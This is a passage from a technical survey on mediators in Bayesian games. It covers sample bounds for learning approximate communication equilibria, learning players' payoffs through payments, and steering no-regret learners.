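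When interests differ, the prior matters because it determines who gains by lying or disobeying. Suppose each of $n$ players has at most $k$ types, types are independent, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Player $i$ has type $\theta_i$, reports $\theta_i'$, and answers each recommendation $a_i$ with $\phi(a_i)$. If the others have types $\theta_{-i}$, she expects

$$h(\theta_{-i}) = \sum_{a} \pi(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}; a)\, v_i\big(\theta; \phi(a_i), a_{-i}\big).$$

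Her interim payoff is the average of $h$ over the others' types. However erratic the rule $\pi$ is, $h$ takes values between 0 and 1, so the theorem of Guo and colleagues applies. If the mediator draws each player's type separately from that player's own column of samples, then with about $nk/\varepsilon^2$ samples all such averages are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ at once, for every rule, lie and response.

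The mediator can then proceed as follows.

1. It forms the product distribution $E$ from the separate columns of samples.
2. Among all rules under which no type can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ when types follow $E$, it finds the one that best serves its goal. It includes types that are missing from the samples, so it must know the list of possible types.
3. It uses this rule with the real players.

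To see why this works, let $\pi^*$ be the best exact communication equilibrium under the true prior. A gain is the difference between two payoffs, so under $E$ nobody can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ from deviating from $\pi^*$. The search in step 2 therefore considers $\pi^*$. If the mediator's goal is also a quantity between 0 and 1, its value under $E$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value for every rule. The chosen rule looks at least as good as $\pi^*$ under $E$, so it is truly worse by at most $2\varepsilon$. Under the true prior, a player can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ more than she could under $E$, which makes the chosen rule a $4\varepsilon$-approximate communication equilibrium. $\blacksquare$

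The list may include a type that never occurs. The definition places no condition on what $\pi^*$ does for that type, but step 2 does. The mediator can complete $\pi^*$ by giving that type the result of its best lie and best response. This gives other players no new opportunities, because they could already have told that lie and responded in the same way.

The allowance of $2\varepsilon$ in step 2 is important because sampling error can create apparent gains from misreporting. Suppose 55 percent of each bidder's samples in the auction with values 7 and 8 happen to be 7. Under the sample distribution, a bidder with value 8 would appear to gain 15 cents by reporting 7, because the matching rule would then tell her to bid 3 with probability 55 percent instead of 45 percent. A mediator that required exact incentive compatibility in the sample auction would reject this rule, even though it is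 exactly incentive-compatible in the real auction.

Guo and colleagues keep the number of samples proportional to $n$ by measuring error with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event. With $N$ samples it is about $\sqrt{k/N}$ for each player, so adding it over $n$ players gives $n\sqrt{k/N}$, which would require $n^2k/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The squared Hellinger distance is about $k/N$ for each player, and for independent players the squares add up to at most about $nk/N$. Since total variation distance is at most $\sqrt2$ times the Hellinger distance, about $nk/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice.

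They also construct a learning problem that requires this many samples. That problem is not about equilibria, so learning communication equilibria might take fewer.

### Values on a continuous scale

The bound $nk/\varepsilon^2$ is useless when a bidder can have infinitely many values. In a first-price auction with independent private values between 0 and $H$, the mediator can round values by dividing the range into cells of width $\varepsilon$ and having each bidder report only the cell that contains her value. Each bidder then has only about $H/\varepsilon$ possible reports, but we still need to determine how much the mediator loses by ignoring differences within a cell.

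The argument that it loses little uses a hypothetical mediator that knows the distribution and has an exact communication equilibrium $\pi^*$ for precise values. After the bidders report their cells, the mediator draws a substitute value for each bidder from her true distribution within her cell. It then makes the recommendations that $\pi^*$ gives for these substitute values.

Let $U(v)$ be what a bidder with value $v$ earns under $\pi^*$. Suppose she reports her cell honestly and the mediator draws $v'$ as her substitute.

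- She earns at least $U(v') - \varepsilon$ by obeying, because $v$ and $v'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and she wins at most one item.
- $U(v')$ is at least $U(v) - \varepsilon$, because under $\pi^*$ a bidder with value $v'$ could have reported $v$ and obeyed.
- If she names another cell and disobeys, she earns at most $U(v)$. Her deviation amounts to telling a random lie under $\pi^*$, where no lie pays.

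She can therefore gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by deviating. Because values are independent, the rivals' substitute values have the same distribution as their real ones, so the distribution of bids, and hence the seller's revenue, doesn't change. Welfare changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

The real mediator can't draw these substitutes, because it doesn't know the distribution. But it now knows that some rule based only on cells is nearly as good as the best precise one. It can round its samples and search among such rules, as it did with finitely many types. Payoffs range over an interval of order $H$, so the number of samples is about

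$$n \cdot \frac{H}{\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{nH^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

and bidders' incentives hold up to a small multiple of $\varepsilon$. With ten bidders, values up to 10 dollars and an error of 10 cents, this is 10 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding figure for recommendation-only equilibria is 100,000.

*The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (Gonczarowski and Weinberg, 2018) uses substitute values in a related proof about a seller choosing an auction for several items. Bidders there can lie, but they receive no recommendations to disobey. In the mediator's problem, players can also disobey, and the argument above covers this because $\pi^*$ makes every double deviation unprofitable.

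Their setting suggests how to treat simultaneous first-price auctions, for which Fu and Lin had no substitute for monotonicity. Suppose a bidder's total value is the sum of her values for the items she wins, and all these values are independent. With $q$ items, the mediator can treat each value as a separate column of samples and use cells of width $\varepsilon/q$. The same derivation gives about $nq^4H^3/\varepsilon^3$ samples, which grows quickly with $q$ but not exponentially.

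It is unclear whether a first-price auction needs the extra factor of $H/\varepsilon$. In revenue maximisation, rounding also gives a bound of $n/\varepsilon^3$ for values between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues reduce it to $n/\varepsilon^2$ using strong monotonicity, which means that the best auction for one distribution earns at least as much when bidders' values tend to be higher. Communication equilibria have no obvious counterpart to this property. In the auction with values 7 and 8, for example, if 8 becomes more likely, bidders start lying to the mediator and the matching rule is no longer an equilibrium.

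### Why exact equilibria are out of reach

The mediator can't generally learn an exact communication equilibrium, even with two types. In the earlier example, the sender always wants the receiver to choose h, while the receiver wants to match the sender's type. The mediator's recommendation can't depend on the report, so the receiver must always choose h if type H has probability above one half, and always l if the probability is below one half. If the probability is 0.501, the mediator needs on the order of a million samples to tell which case applies, and this number grows without limit as the probability approaches one half. However, a wrong choice at 0.501 lowers the receiver's expected payoff by only 0.002.

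Gonczarowski and Weinberg discuss a known method for turning an auction where bidders gain little by lying into one where they gain nothing. With several bidders, the method needs a number of samples exponential in the number of items, and Gonczarowski and Weinberg leave open whether a polynomial number could suffice. A mediator has fewer tools for this than an auctioneer, because it can't change payments or impose an allocation.

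In an economic example from Dai and Merotto, the existence of useful exact equilibria depends on extreme values. Firms compete by setting prices, and each privately knows either its own cost or the strength of its own demand. Dai and Merotto ask whether a mediator can change the outcome at all compared with no communication.

When firms have private costs, a mediator cannot get them both to report honestly and to obey its recommendations, because a firm with higher costs wants to charge more but benefits less when its competitors charge more. This is true for any distribution of costs, so a mediator could know it without samples.

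With private demand, communication can change the outcome if and only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Every firm would like its competitors to believe that demand for its product is high, since they would then charge more. To make a low report attractive, the mediator sometimes reveals that all firms reported demand below a cutoff. A firm that reports low demand therefore learns more about its competitors' prices, but those prices are lower on average. Only a firm with sufficiently low demand finds this worthwhile.

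Suppose demand is that low in one case in a million. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain no such case, so they can't show whether an exact equilibrium with useful communication exists. A mediator that misses such an equilibrium probably loses little on average, because it would seldom have had anything to reveal.

### Learning the whole set

When types are independent and finite in number, enough samples to find a nearly best equilibrium are also enough to approximate the whole set of equilibria. With that many samples, one can estimate the gain from any deviation under any rule to within $2\varepsilon$. Each $\eta$-approximate communication equilibrium under the sample distribution is therefore an $(\eta + 2\varepsilon)$-approximate one under the true prior, and vice versa.

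With continuous values this fails if the mediator allows every rule. Suppose two bidders' values are uniform between 7 and 8 dollars and the possible bids are still 0, 3 and 6. Half of each bidder's sampled values are in group A and the other half are in group B. Her unsampled values are in A if they are below 7.90 and in B otherwise. The mediator tells both bidders to bid 3 if their reported values are in the same group and 6 if they aren't.

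This is the matching rule with groups in place of values. Under the sample distribution, each group has probability one half, and the rule is an exact communication equilibrium for every value between 7 and 8. But the true probability of A is 0.9. A bidder whose value is in B is told to bid 3 a tenth of the time if she is honest and nine tenths of the time if she claims a value in A, so she gains 1.20 dollars by lying. More samples don't help, because such a rule exists however many are drawn.

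Samples can also make an exact equilibrium look as if it isn't one, even when the rule is fixed before any samples are drawn. Suppose bidder 1's report selects a set of values from an infinite collection, and both bidders bid 3 if bidder 2's value is in that set and 6 otherwise. Bidder 2's value has probability one half of being in any given set. The collection also contains each set's complement, and bidder 1's values select a set and its complement equally often. Every report by either bidder then leads to a bid of 3 half the time, so the rule is an exact equilibrium. But if the collection is rich enough, some set in it contains all of bidder 2's sampled values. On the samples, bidder 1 then seems able to secure a bid of 3 every time by reporting a value that selects that set.

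The mediator can avoid both mistakes by limiting how finely a rule may distinguish between values. It can require the same recommendations throughout each cell of a grid, or limit how often the recommendations may change as a bidder's value rises. For example, if group A must consist of at most $J$ intervals, about $J/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate its probability to within $\varepsilon$ for all choices of intervals at once. The rule built around the samples violates such a limit, because with a thousand samples it switches between the groups hundreds of times.

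Balcan and colleagues face a related difficulty in measuring how much a bidder could gain by lying in an auction. They check only finitely many pairs of true and reported values, so they have to prove that no unchecked lie is much more profitable than the ones they check. A bidder's payoff can jump when her bid passes a rival's, so two nearly equal bids may earn very different payoffs. A uniform grid works if these jumps are dispersed, meaning that no small interval contains too many of them. With truthful rivals, the jumps occur at the rivals' values, which are dispersed if no narrow range of values is too likely. A mediator's rule can create jumps anywhere, so for communication equilibria the condition would have to restrict the rule itself.

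By the argument with substitute values, every exact communication equilibrium of the first-price auction has a version based on grid cells that produces the same joint distribution of cells and bids. The mediator can therefore learn approximately which outcomes are achievable, but it can't certify every rule that distinguishes between arbitrarily close values.

### Correlated values

If values are correlated, a bidder can infer something about her rivals' values from her own, so the mediator has to estimate a separate distribution of rival values for each value she might have. Fu and Lin note that the number of samples any simple method needs then grows in proportion to the number of possible values, even if bids are monotone.

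Rare values become a serious problem. Suppose each bidder in the original small auction has value 10 with probability 1/100 and value 4 otherwise. The mediator recommends the low strategy, bidding 0 with value 4 and 3 with value 10. Consider a bidder with value 10 under two possible priors.

| When her value is 10, her rival's value is | She obeys and bids 3 | She disobeys and bids 6 |
|---|---|---|
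| always 4 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| always 10 | 3.50 | 4.00 |

With twenty samples, the mediator will more likely than not never see the value 10, and then it can't tell which row applies. If values were independent, it could use all the other samples to learn what her rival would do.

The loss is large only interim because the value 10 is so rare, so the ex ante and interim guarantees need separate treatment. For an ex ante guarantee, the mediator needs accurate averages over complete combinations of types. There are $k^n$ such combinations. Lin recalls that estimating an arbitrary distribution over them requires about $k^n/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and that this many are sufficient. By the argument for independent types, they are also enough to find a nearly best communication equilibrium ex ante. Collecting that many samples is practical for two players with ten types each, but not for ten players.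 Fewer might sometimes be enough to find an equilibrium, since it may depend on only a few features of the prior.

For an interim guarantee, a type with probability $p$ appears in only a fraction $p$ of the samples. The mediator must estimate a distribution over the $k^{n-1}$ combinations of the others' types from that fraction alone, which takes about

$$\frac{k^{n-1}}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. If all $k$ types are equally likely, this is again $k^n/\varepsilon^2$. Without a lower limit on $p$, no fixed number of samples works for all priors. Simulated play has the same difficulty, because to draw the others' types given a player's own, a mediator with only a list of samples would have to discard every sample in which she has a different type.

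Fu and Lin ask whether there is a useful middle ground between independent and arbitrarily correlated values. *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions* (2021) mentions research on learning auctions when the correlation follows a Markov random field, a model in which each value depends directly on only a few others. For example, if $n$ bidders with $k$ possible values each are in a known order, and each value depends directly only on the one before it, the prior has about $nk^2$ probabilities to estimate. For ten bidders with ten values each, that is 1,000, compared with ten billion under arbitrary correlation. This suggests that a mediator could learn a nearly best communication equilibrium ex ante from a manageable number of samples, though rare values would still limit any interim guarantee.

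### Few samples can still mean slow computation

The derivation for finitely many types also applies to games other than auctions, and payoffs may depend on everybody's types and actions. It therefore partly answers Fu and Lin's broader question about which Bayesian games a mediator can learn from samples. If the types are also independent, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to $nk$.

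Finding the best rule can still take far too long. With ten bidders, ten possible values and ten possible bids, $nk/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 samples for an error of a tenth of the payoff range, but the linear programme has $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, unknown probabilities. With two bidders it has only 10,000, so the mediator could solve it. Gonczarowski and Weinberg's algorithm has a similar limitation. It needs few samples but relies on a solver for the case where the distribution is known, and nobody has a fast one for several items. In both problems, a fast solver for a known distribution would make learning from samples fast too.

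Finding some communication equilibrium is easier, even when values are correlated. Chen and colleagues prove their hardness result for first-price auctions whose prior is an explicit list of value combinations with probabilities, and a list of samples has this form. A mediator looking for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the sample auction could therefore face a PPAD-complete problem. Given the same list, Fujii's algorithm finds an approximate communication equilibrium in polynomial time, because it is easy to draw the rivals' values from the entries that contain a given bidder's value.

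## Learning from observed outcomes when payoffs are unknown

Fu and Lin's mediator knows the payoffs and has to learn how likely each type is. Yorulmaz and Başar study a mediator that knows the probabilities of all chance events but not the payoffs. It has to learn what the players want by watching how they respond to payments over many rounds.

Behaviour reveals only part of a player's payoffs. Suppose the row driver in Chicken earned an extra 10 whenever the column driver swerved. Her own choice wouldn't affect this bonus, so she would drive as before. The mediator can therefore learn only how much better one of her actions is than another, given what the others do. These differences are enough to compute every equilibrium, but not to tell which one has the highest total payoff, so Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the mediator already knows its own goal, which assigns a number between 0 and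 1 to every outcome.

### Measuring a preference with payments

Suppose a commuter can go by car or by train, and the car is worth 0.3 more to her. A mediator that knows only that she keeps her regret low can't measure this difference by raising the payment for taking the train until she switches. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If she has already earned 50 more than any fixed choice would have given her, for example, she can behave in any way for the next 50 rounds and still have no regret.

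Yorulmaz and Başar solve this problem by giving each test a new context, a label that the player sees. They assume that she learns separately in each context, with regret of at most $C\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ rounds there, for some constant $C$. If the payment were close to the true difference of 0.3, she would be almost indifferent and the test would reveal little. The mediator therefore tests two payments, which can't both be close to the true difference. With $C = 1$, the mediator proceeds as follows.

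1. It knows only that the difference is between 0 and 1. It offers 0.25 for taking the train in one test and 0.75 in the other, for 256 rounds each.
2. At 0.75 the train is better by 0.45. Each car trip adds 0.45 to her regret, which can't exceed $\sqrt{256} = 16$, so she takes the car at most 35 times. The mediator sees her take the train in more than three quarters of the rounds. It concludes that the difference is at most 0.833, which is the payment plus a margin for her regret.
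3. At 0.25 the car is better by only 0.05, so her regret stays below 16 whatever she does. If she takes the train at least three quarters of the time, the mediator concludes that the difference is at most 0.333. If she takes it at most a quarter of the time, it concludes that the difference is at least 0.167. Otherwise it draws no conclusion from this test.

The true difference of 0.3 remains in the range in every case. The mediator then repeats the two tests on the smaller range, which shrinks by at least a sixth each time. Halving the range makes the tests four times as long, so the last tests take up most of the rounds. The total number of rounds is of order $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ for each action.

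The dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be much better, because a player whose average regret may be as high as $C/\sqrt{T}$ can ignore any smaller difference. But the constant in the proof is about 1,700, so with $C = 1$ the proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.1 only after about 170,000 rounds per action.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a different method that also takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The mediator repeatedly lowers the payment for the action the player chooses and raises the payments for the other actions. On average, the payments come to offset her preferences, which reveals them.

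With several players, both methods keep the other players' behaviour nearly fixed while testing one player. They pay each of the others 2 for taking a prescribed action, which is more than any of them could gain by choosing a different one. For $n$ players with $M$ combinations of actions, Yorulmaz and Başar's method takes about $Mn^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The earlier bound grows with the fifth power of $M$.

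### The equilibrium that the mediator aims for

In games with several moves, Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator aims for an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced. The mediator draws a complete plan for every player before play starts, but reveals each recommended action only when the player reaches that decision. A player who disobeys receives no further recommendations, while the others still get theirs.

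Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of the plans $s$, and $U_i(s)$ player $i$'s expected payoff when everybody follows them. Consider a player who obeys until she reaches decision $I$ and hears $a$, and then switches to a plan $t$ of her own. Write $s_i^{I \to t}$ for the resulting behaviour. The equilibrium requires that

$$\sum_{s \,:\, s_i(I) = a} \mu(s)\,\Big[\,U_i\big(s_i^{I \to t}, s_{-i}\big) - U_i(s)\,\Big] \;\le\; 0$$

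for every player, decision, recommendation and plan $t$. The sum includes only plans whose earlier actions allow player $i$ to reach $I$.

The players receive labels, recommendations and payments but send the mediator no messages. The mediator still sees, after each round, every decision point the players reached. In a Bayesian game a player's decision point is her type, so the mediator learns the types without asking. In the game with four boxes and $r = 0.3$, it could therefore aim for the agent-normal-form equilibrium that a mediator relying on reports can't achieve.

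To check the inequality, the mediator has to learn how much each action is worth from a given decision onwards, for every combination of plans. It uses the same pairs of tests, but learns only from rounds in which the player reaches the decision. If she reaches it with probability $\rho$, the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of $1/\rho^2$.

The number of tests is an even greater obstacle. A game with two players, each with ten equally likely types and two actions, has about a million strategy profiles, which gives 42 million quantities to learn. For an accuracy of 0.1, the bound exceeds a trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method tests each quantity separately, although the payoff table has only 800 entries and the quantities therefore depend largely on the same payoffs.

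### Why average payments can vanish

A mediator that knows which equilibrium it wants still has to get the players to play it. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study this problem for a mediator that knows the payoffs. A stag hunt from Yorulmaz and Başar's experiments shows how their payments work. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

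| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| Hare | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

"Everyone hunts stag" and "everyone hunts hare" are both equilibria, and players who are used to hunting hare have no reason to change. The mediator promises each player a small bonus $\alpha$ for hunting stag, plus 1 more if the other player hunts hare. A player then gets $1 + \alpha$ from hunting stag whatever the other does, compared with at most 0.7 from hunting hare. Once both hunt stag, the mediator pays each player only $\alpha$.

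A larger bonus makes players comply sooner but costs more once they do. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, a bonus of order $T^{-1/4}$ balances the two effects. Average payments and the distance from the desired outcome then shrink at the same rate.

The mediator's total payments must still grow without limit. If its budget were fixed, the players could hunt hare whenever the current payments left that an equilibrium. To make it stop being one, the mediator would have to offer money that the players could collect, which would eventually exhaust the budget.

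In games with several moves, the mediator sees only the moves players make, not what they would have done at points that play did not reach. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that no fixed limit on the payment per round works for all games in this setting. The mediator may only be able to reward cooperation at a point that play rarely reaches, so the reward has to be very large. If the maximum payment may grow with the number of rounds $T$ like $T^{1/8}$, average payments shrink like $T^{-1/8}$ and the distance from the desired outcome shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$.

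Payments alone can't produce every equilibrium. Suppose two players earn 1 each for choosing the same action and lose 1 each otherwise, and the mediator wants their total payoff to be as low as possible. In the worst equilibrium, each player chooses an action by tossing their own coin. But in any round the players can settle on matching actions unless the mediator pays them enough to do something else, so it would have to keep paying. If the mediator can also give advice, it can toss the coins itself and reward the players for following its recommendations. Obedience is a fixed strategy, so the payments that work in the stag hunt also work here.

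### Learning and steering at the same time

Yorulmaz and Başar combine these steps in a procedure called Learn-Compute-Steer.

- **Learn.** The mediator spends about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds on payment tests. When it has estimated all the values it needs, it halves the permitted error and starts again.
- **Compute.** In every round it updates two learning algorithms. One looks for recommendations that serve the mediator's goal, and the other looks for the deviation that would gain a player most under the current estimates.
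- **Steer.** In the remaining rounds it draws recommendations from the average of those computed so far. If everybody obeys, each player gets a small bonus of $T^{-1/8}$. If somebody disobeys, each player who obeyed gets $8nT^{1/8}$.

With high probability, outcomes are within order $T^{-1/4}$ of those under full obedience, up to logarithmic factors. The mediator's average result falls short of its best equilibrium by at most the same order, and average payments are of order $T^{-1/8}$. The table shows these quantities for two players with payoffs between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

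| Rounds | Rounds spent learning | Both gaps | Average payment | Largest steering payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | $10^6$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 160 |
| $10^{16}$ | $10^{12}$ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1,600 |

The mediator must therefore be able to promise payments far larger than anything at stake in the game, though it seldom makes them. In simulations of the stag hunt, the players began to obey the mediator almost at once, while its recommendations improved more slowly.

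Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open whether a mediator that sees only outcomes could find and reach its best equilibrium at the same time. Yorulmaz and Başar show that it can if players learn separately in each context. A real player might instead carry over what she learned in other contexts, and the tests would then no longer be guaranteed to work.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also learn the payoffs first and then steer the players, but only in games where each player moves once. Their mediator may keep paying indefinitely if the resulting behaviour is worth more to it than the payments.

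### Steering towards a communication equilibrium

Zhang, Farina and colleagues state that their method can steer players to any communication equilibrium. They argue that every communication equilibrium is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium, as defined by Bergemann and Morris, and that the method can reach all such equilibria. But they assume that the mediator has perfect information about the game, so it already knows the players' types and can reproduce the behaviour of a communication equilibrium without asking the players anything.

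They also suggest applying one of their algorithms to a larger game that includes the reports, so that the mediator rewards players for being both honest and obedient. But to reward honesty, the mediator has to find out whether a report was true. The algorithm relies on the assumption that the mediator sees the players' full strategies, including what each type would report. Zhang and Sandholm make a similar assumption in their experiments with payments, where the mediator learns whether a player was honest before paying her.

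An auction platform that never sees the bidders' true values can't pay such a bonus. In the auction with values 7 and 8, the matching rule gives a bidder the same expected payoff whichever value she reports, as long as her rival is honest, so she has no regret if she always reports 7. But her rival could then get a recommendation of 3 by always reporting 7 as well, and the rule would stop working. A bonus for reporting 8 would attract bidders with either value. The platform would have to change the rule so that each type strictly prefers to report its true value.

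### Lies that shape what the mediator learns

If the mediator learns from reports, a lie can also affect its recommendations in later rounds. Suppose type H has probability 0.4 in the example where the sender always wants the receiver to choose h. The receiver should always choose l, which earns her 0.6. The mediator doesn't know the probability, so it first collects reports. If the sender also claims H in a quarter of the rounds when her type is L, 55 percent of her reports are H. The mediator then recommends h in every later round, which raises the sender's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the receiver's to 0.4.

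The mediator's final rule ignores reports, so nobody can gain by lying under it. The sender profited from lying earlier, while the mediator was still choosing the rule, and the definition of communication equilibrium covers only lies told under a fixed rule. A receiver who sees her own payoffs would eventually notice that she could do better by disobeying, and stop following the recommendations.

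Low regret doesn't rule out this kind of lie either. Regret compares a player's payoff with what she could have earned from the offers she received, and doesn't account for how her behaviour changed later offers. In the payment tests, the commuter would have to give up money to hide her preference, and the limit on her regret prevents her from doing so for long. But a false report in a survey may not reduce her payoff at the time, so the limit may not prevent it.

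Existing work on this kind of manipulation mostly concerns one informed player and another who is learning about her. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader who estimates a follower's type from noisy observations of the follower's actions. In one case of the model, the two share a task whose size only the follower knows. A leader with the right estimate does a fifth of the task and the follower does two fifths. The follower would like the leader to do all of it, which would happen if the leader believed the task was five times its true size. To create that impression, the follower does more work today than would otherwise be worthwhile.

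Let $C_T$ limit the follower's total distortion over $T$ rounds, measured in squares. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the best guarantee for the leader's total loss is of order

$$\max\big\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,\, T\}\big\}.$$

The leader's average loss still vanishes if the limit grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but if the limit grows in proportion to $T$, the loss need not vanish, whatever learning rule the leader uses. A leader who could reliably tell two similar types apart would give one of them a reason to imitate the other. A little manipulation can also help a leader whose estimates are biased, because it may cancel the bias.

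Other work relies on differences in patience. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) design learning rules in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that react as little as possible to any single action, which reduces the benefit of misleading the learner. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions* (2025) points out that this approach requires the informed player to discount the future more heavily than the learner does. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) also requires the learner to be more patient. Its learner discovers what a strategic receiver believes, even though the receiver may try to mislead it. *Learning to Lead* (2025) is closer to a game with types, because its learner must estimate the preferences of each type of a strategic agent.

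With many players, a mediator can instead limit how much any one report matters. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) and *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) study mediators that collect types and suggest actions in large games. The earlier paper uses methods from data privacy to ensure that changing one player's report barely changes the suggestions the others receive. Honesty and obedience can then be approximately optimal for every combination of types, so the mediator needs no prior. However, these results concern a single round in which the mediator knows how payoffs depend on types.

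If the mediator faced new players in every round, they would also have no long-term motive to lie, because they would not be there to benefit from the rule their reports helped to shape. But the mediator would still need honest reports from the first players before it had enough information to design a rule that rewards honesty. If it ignored their reports at first, those players would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth.
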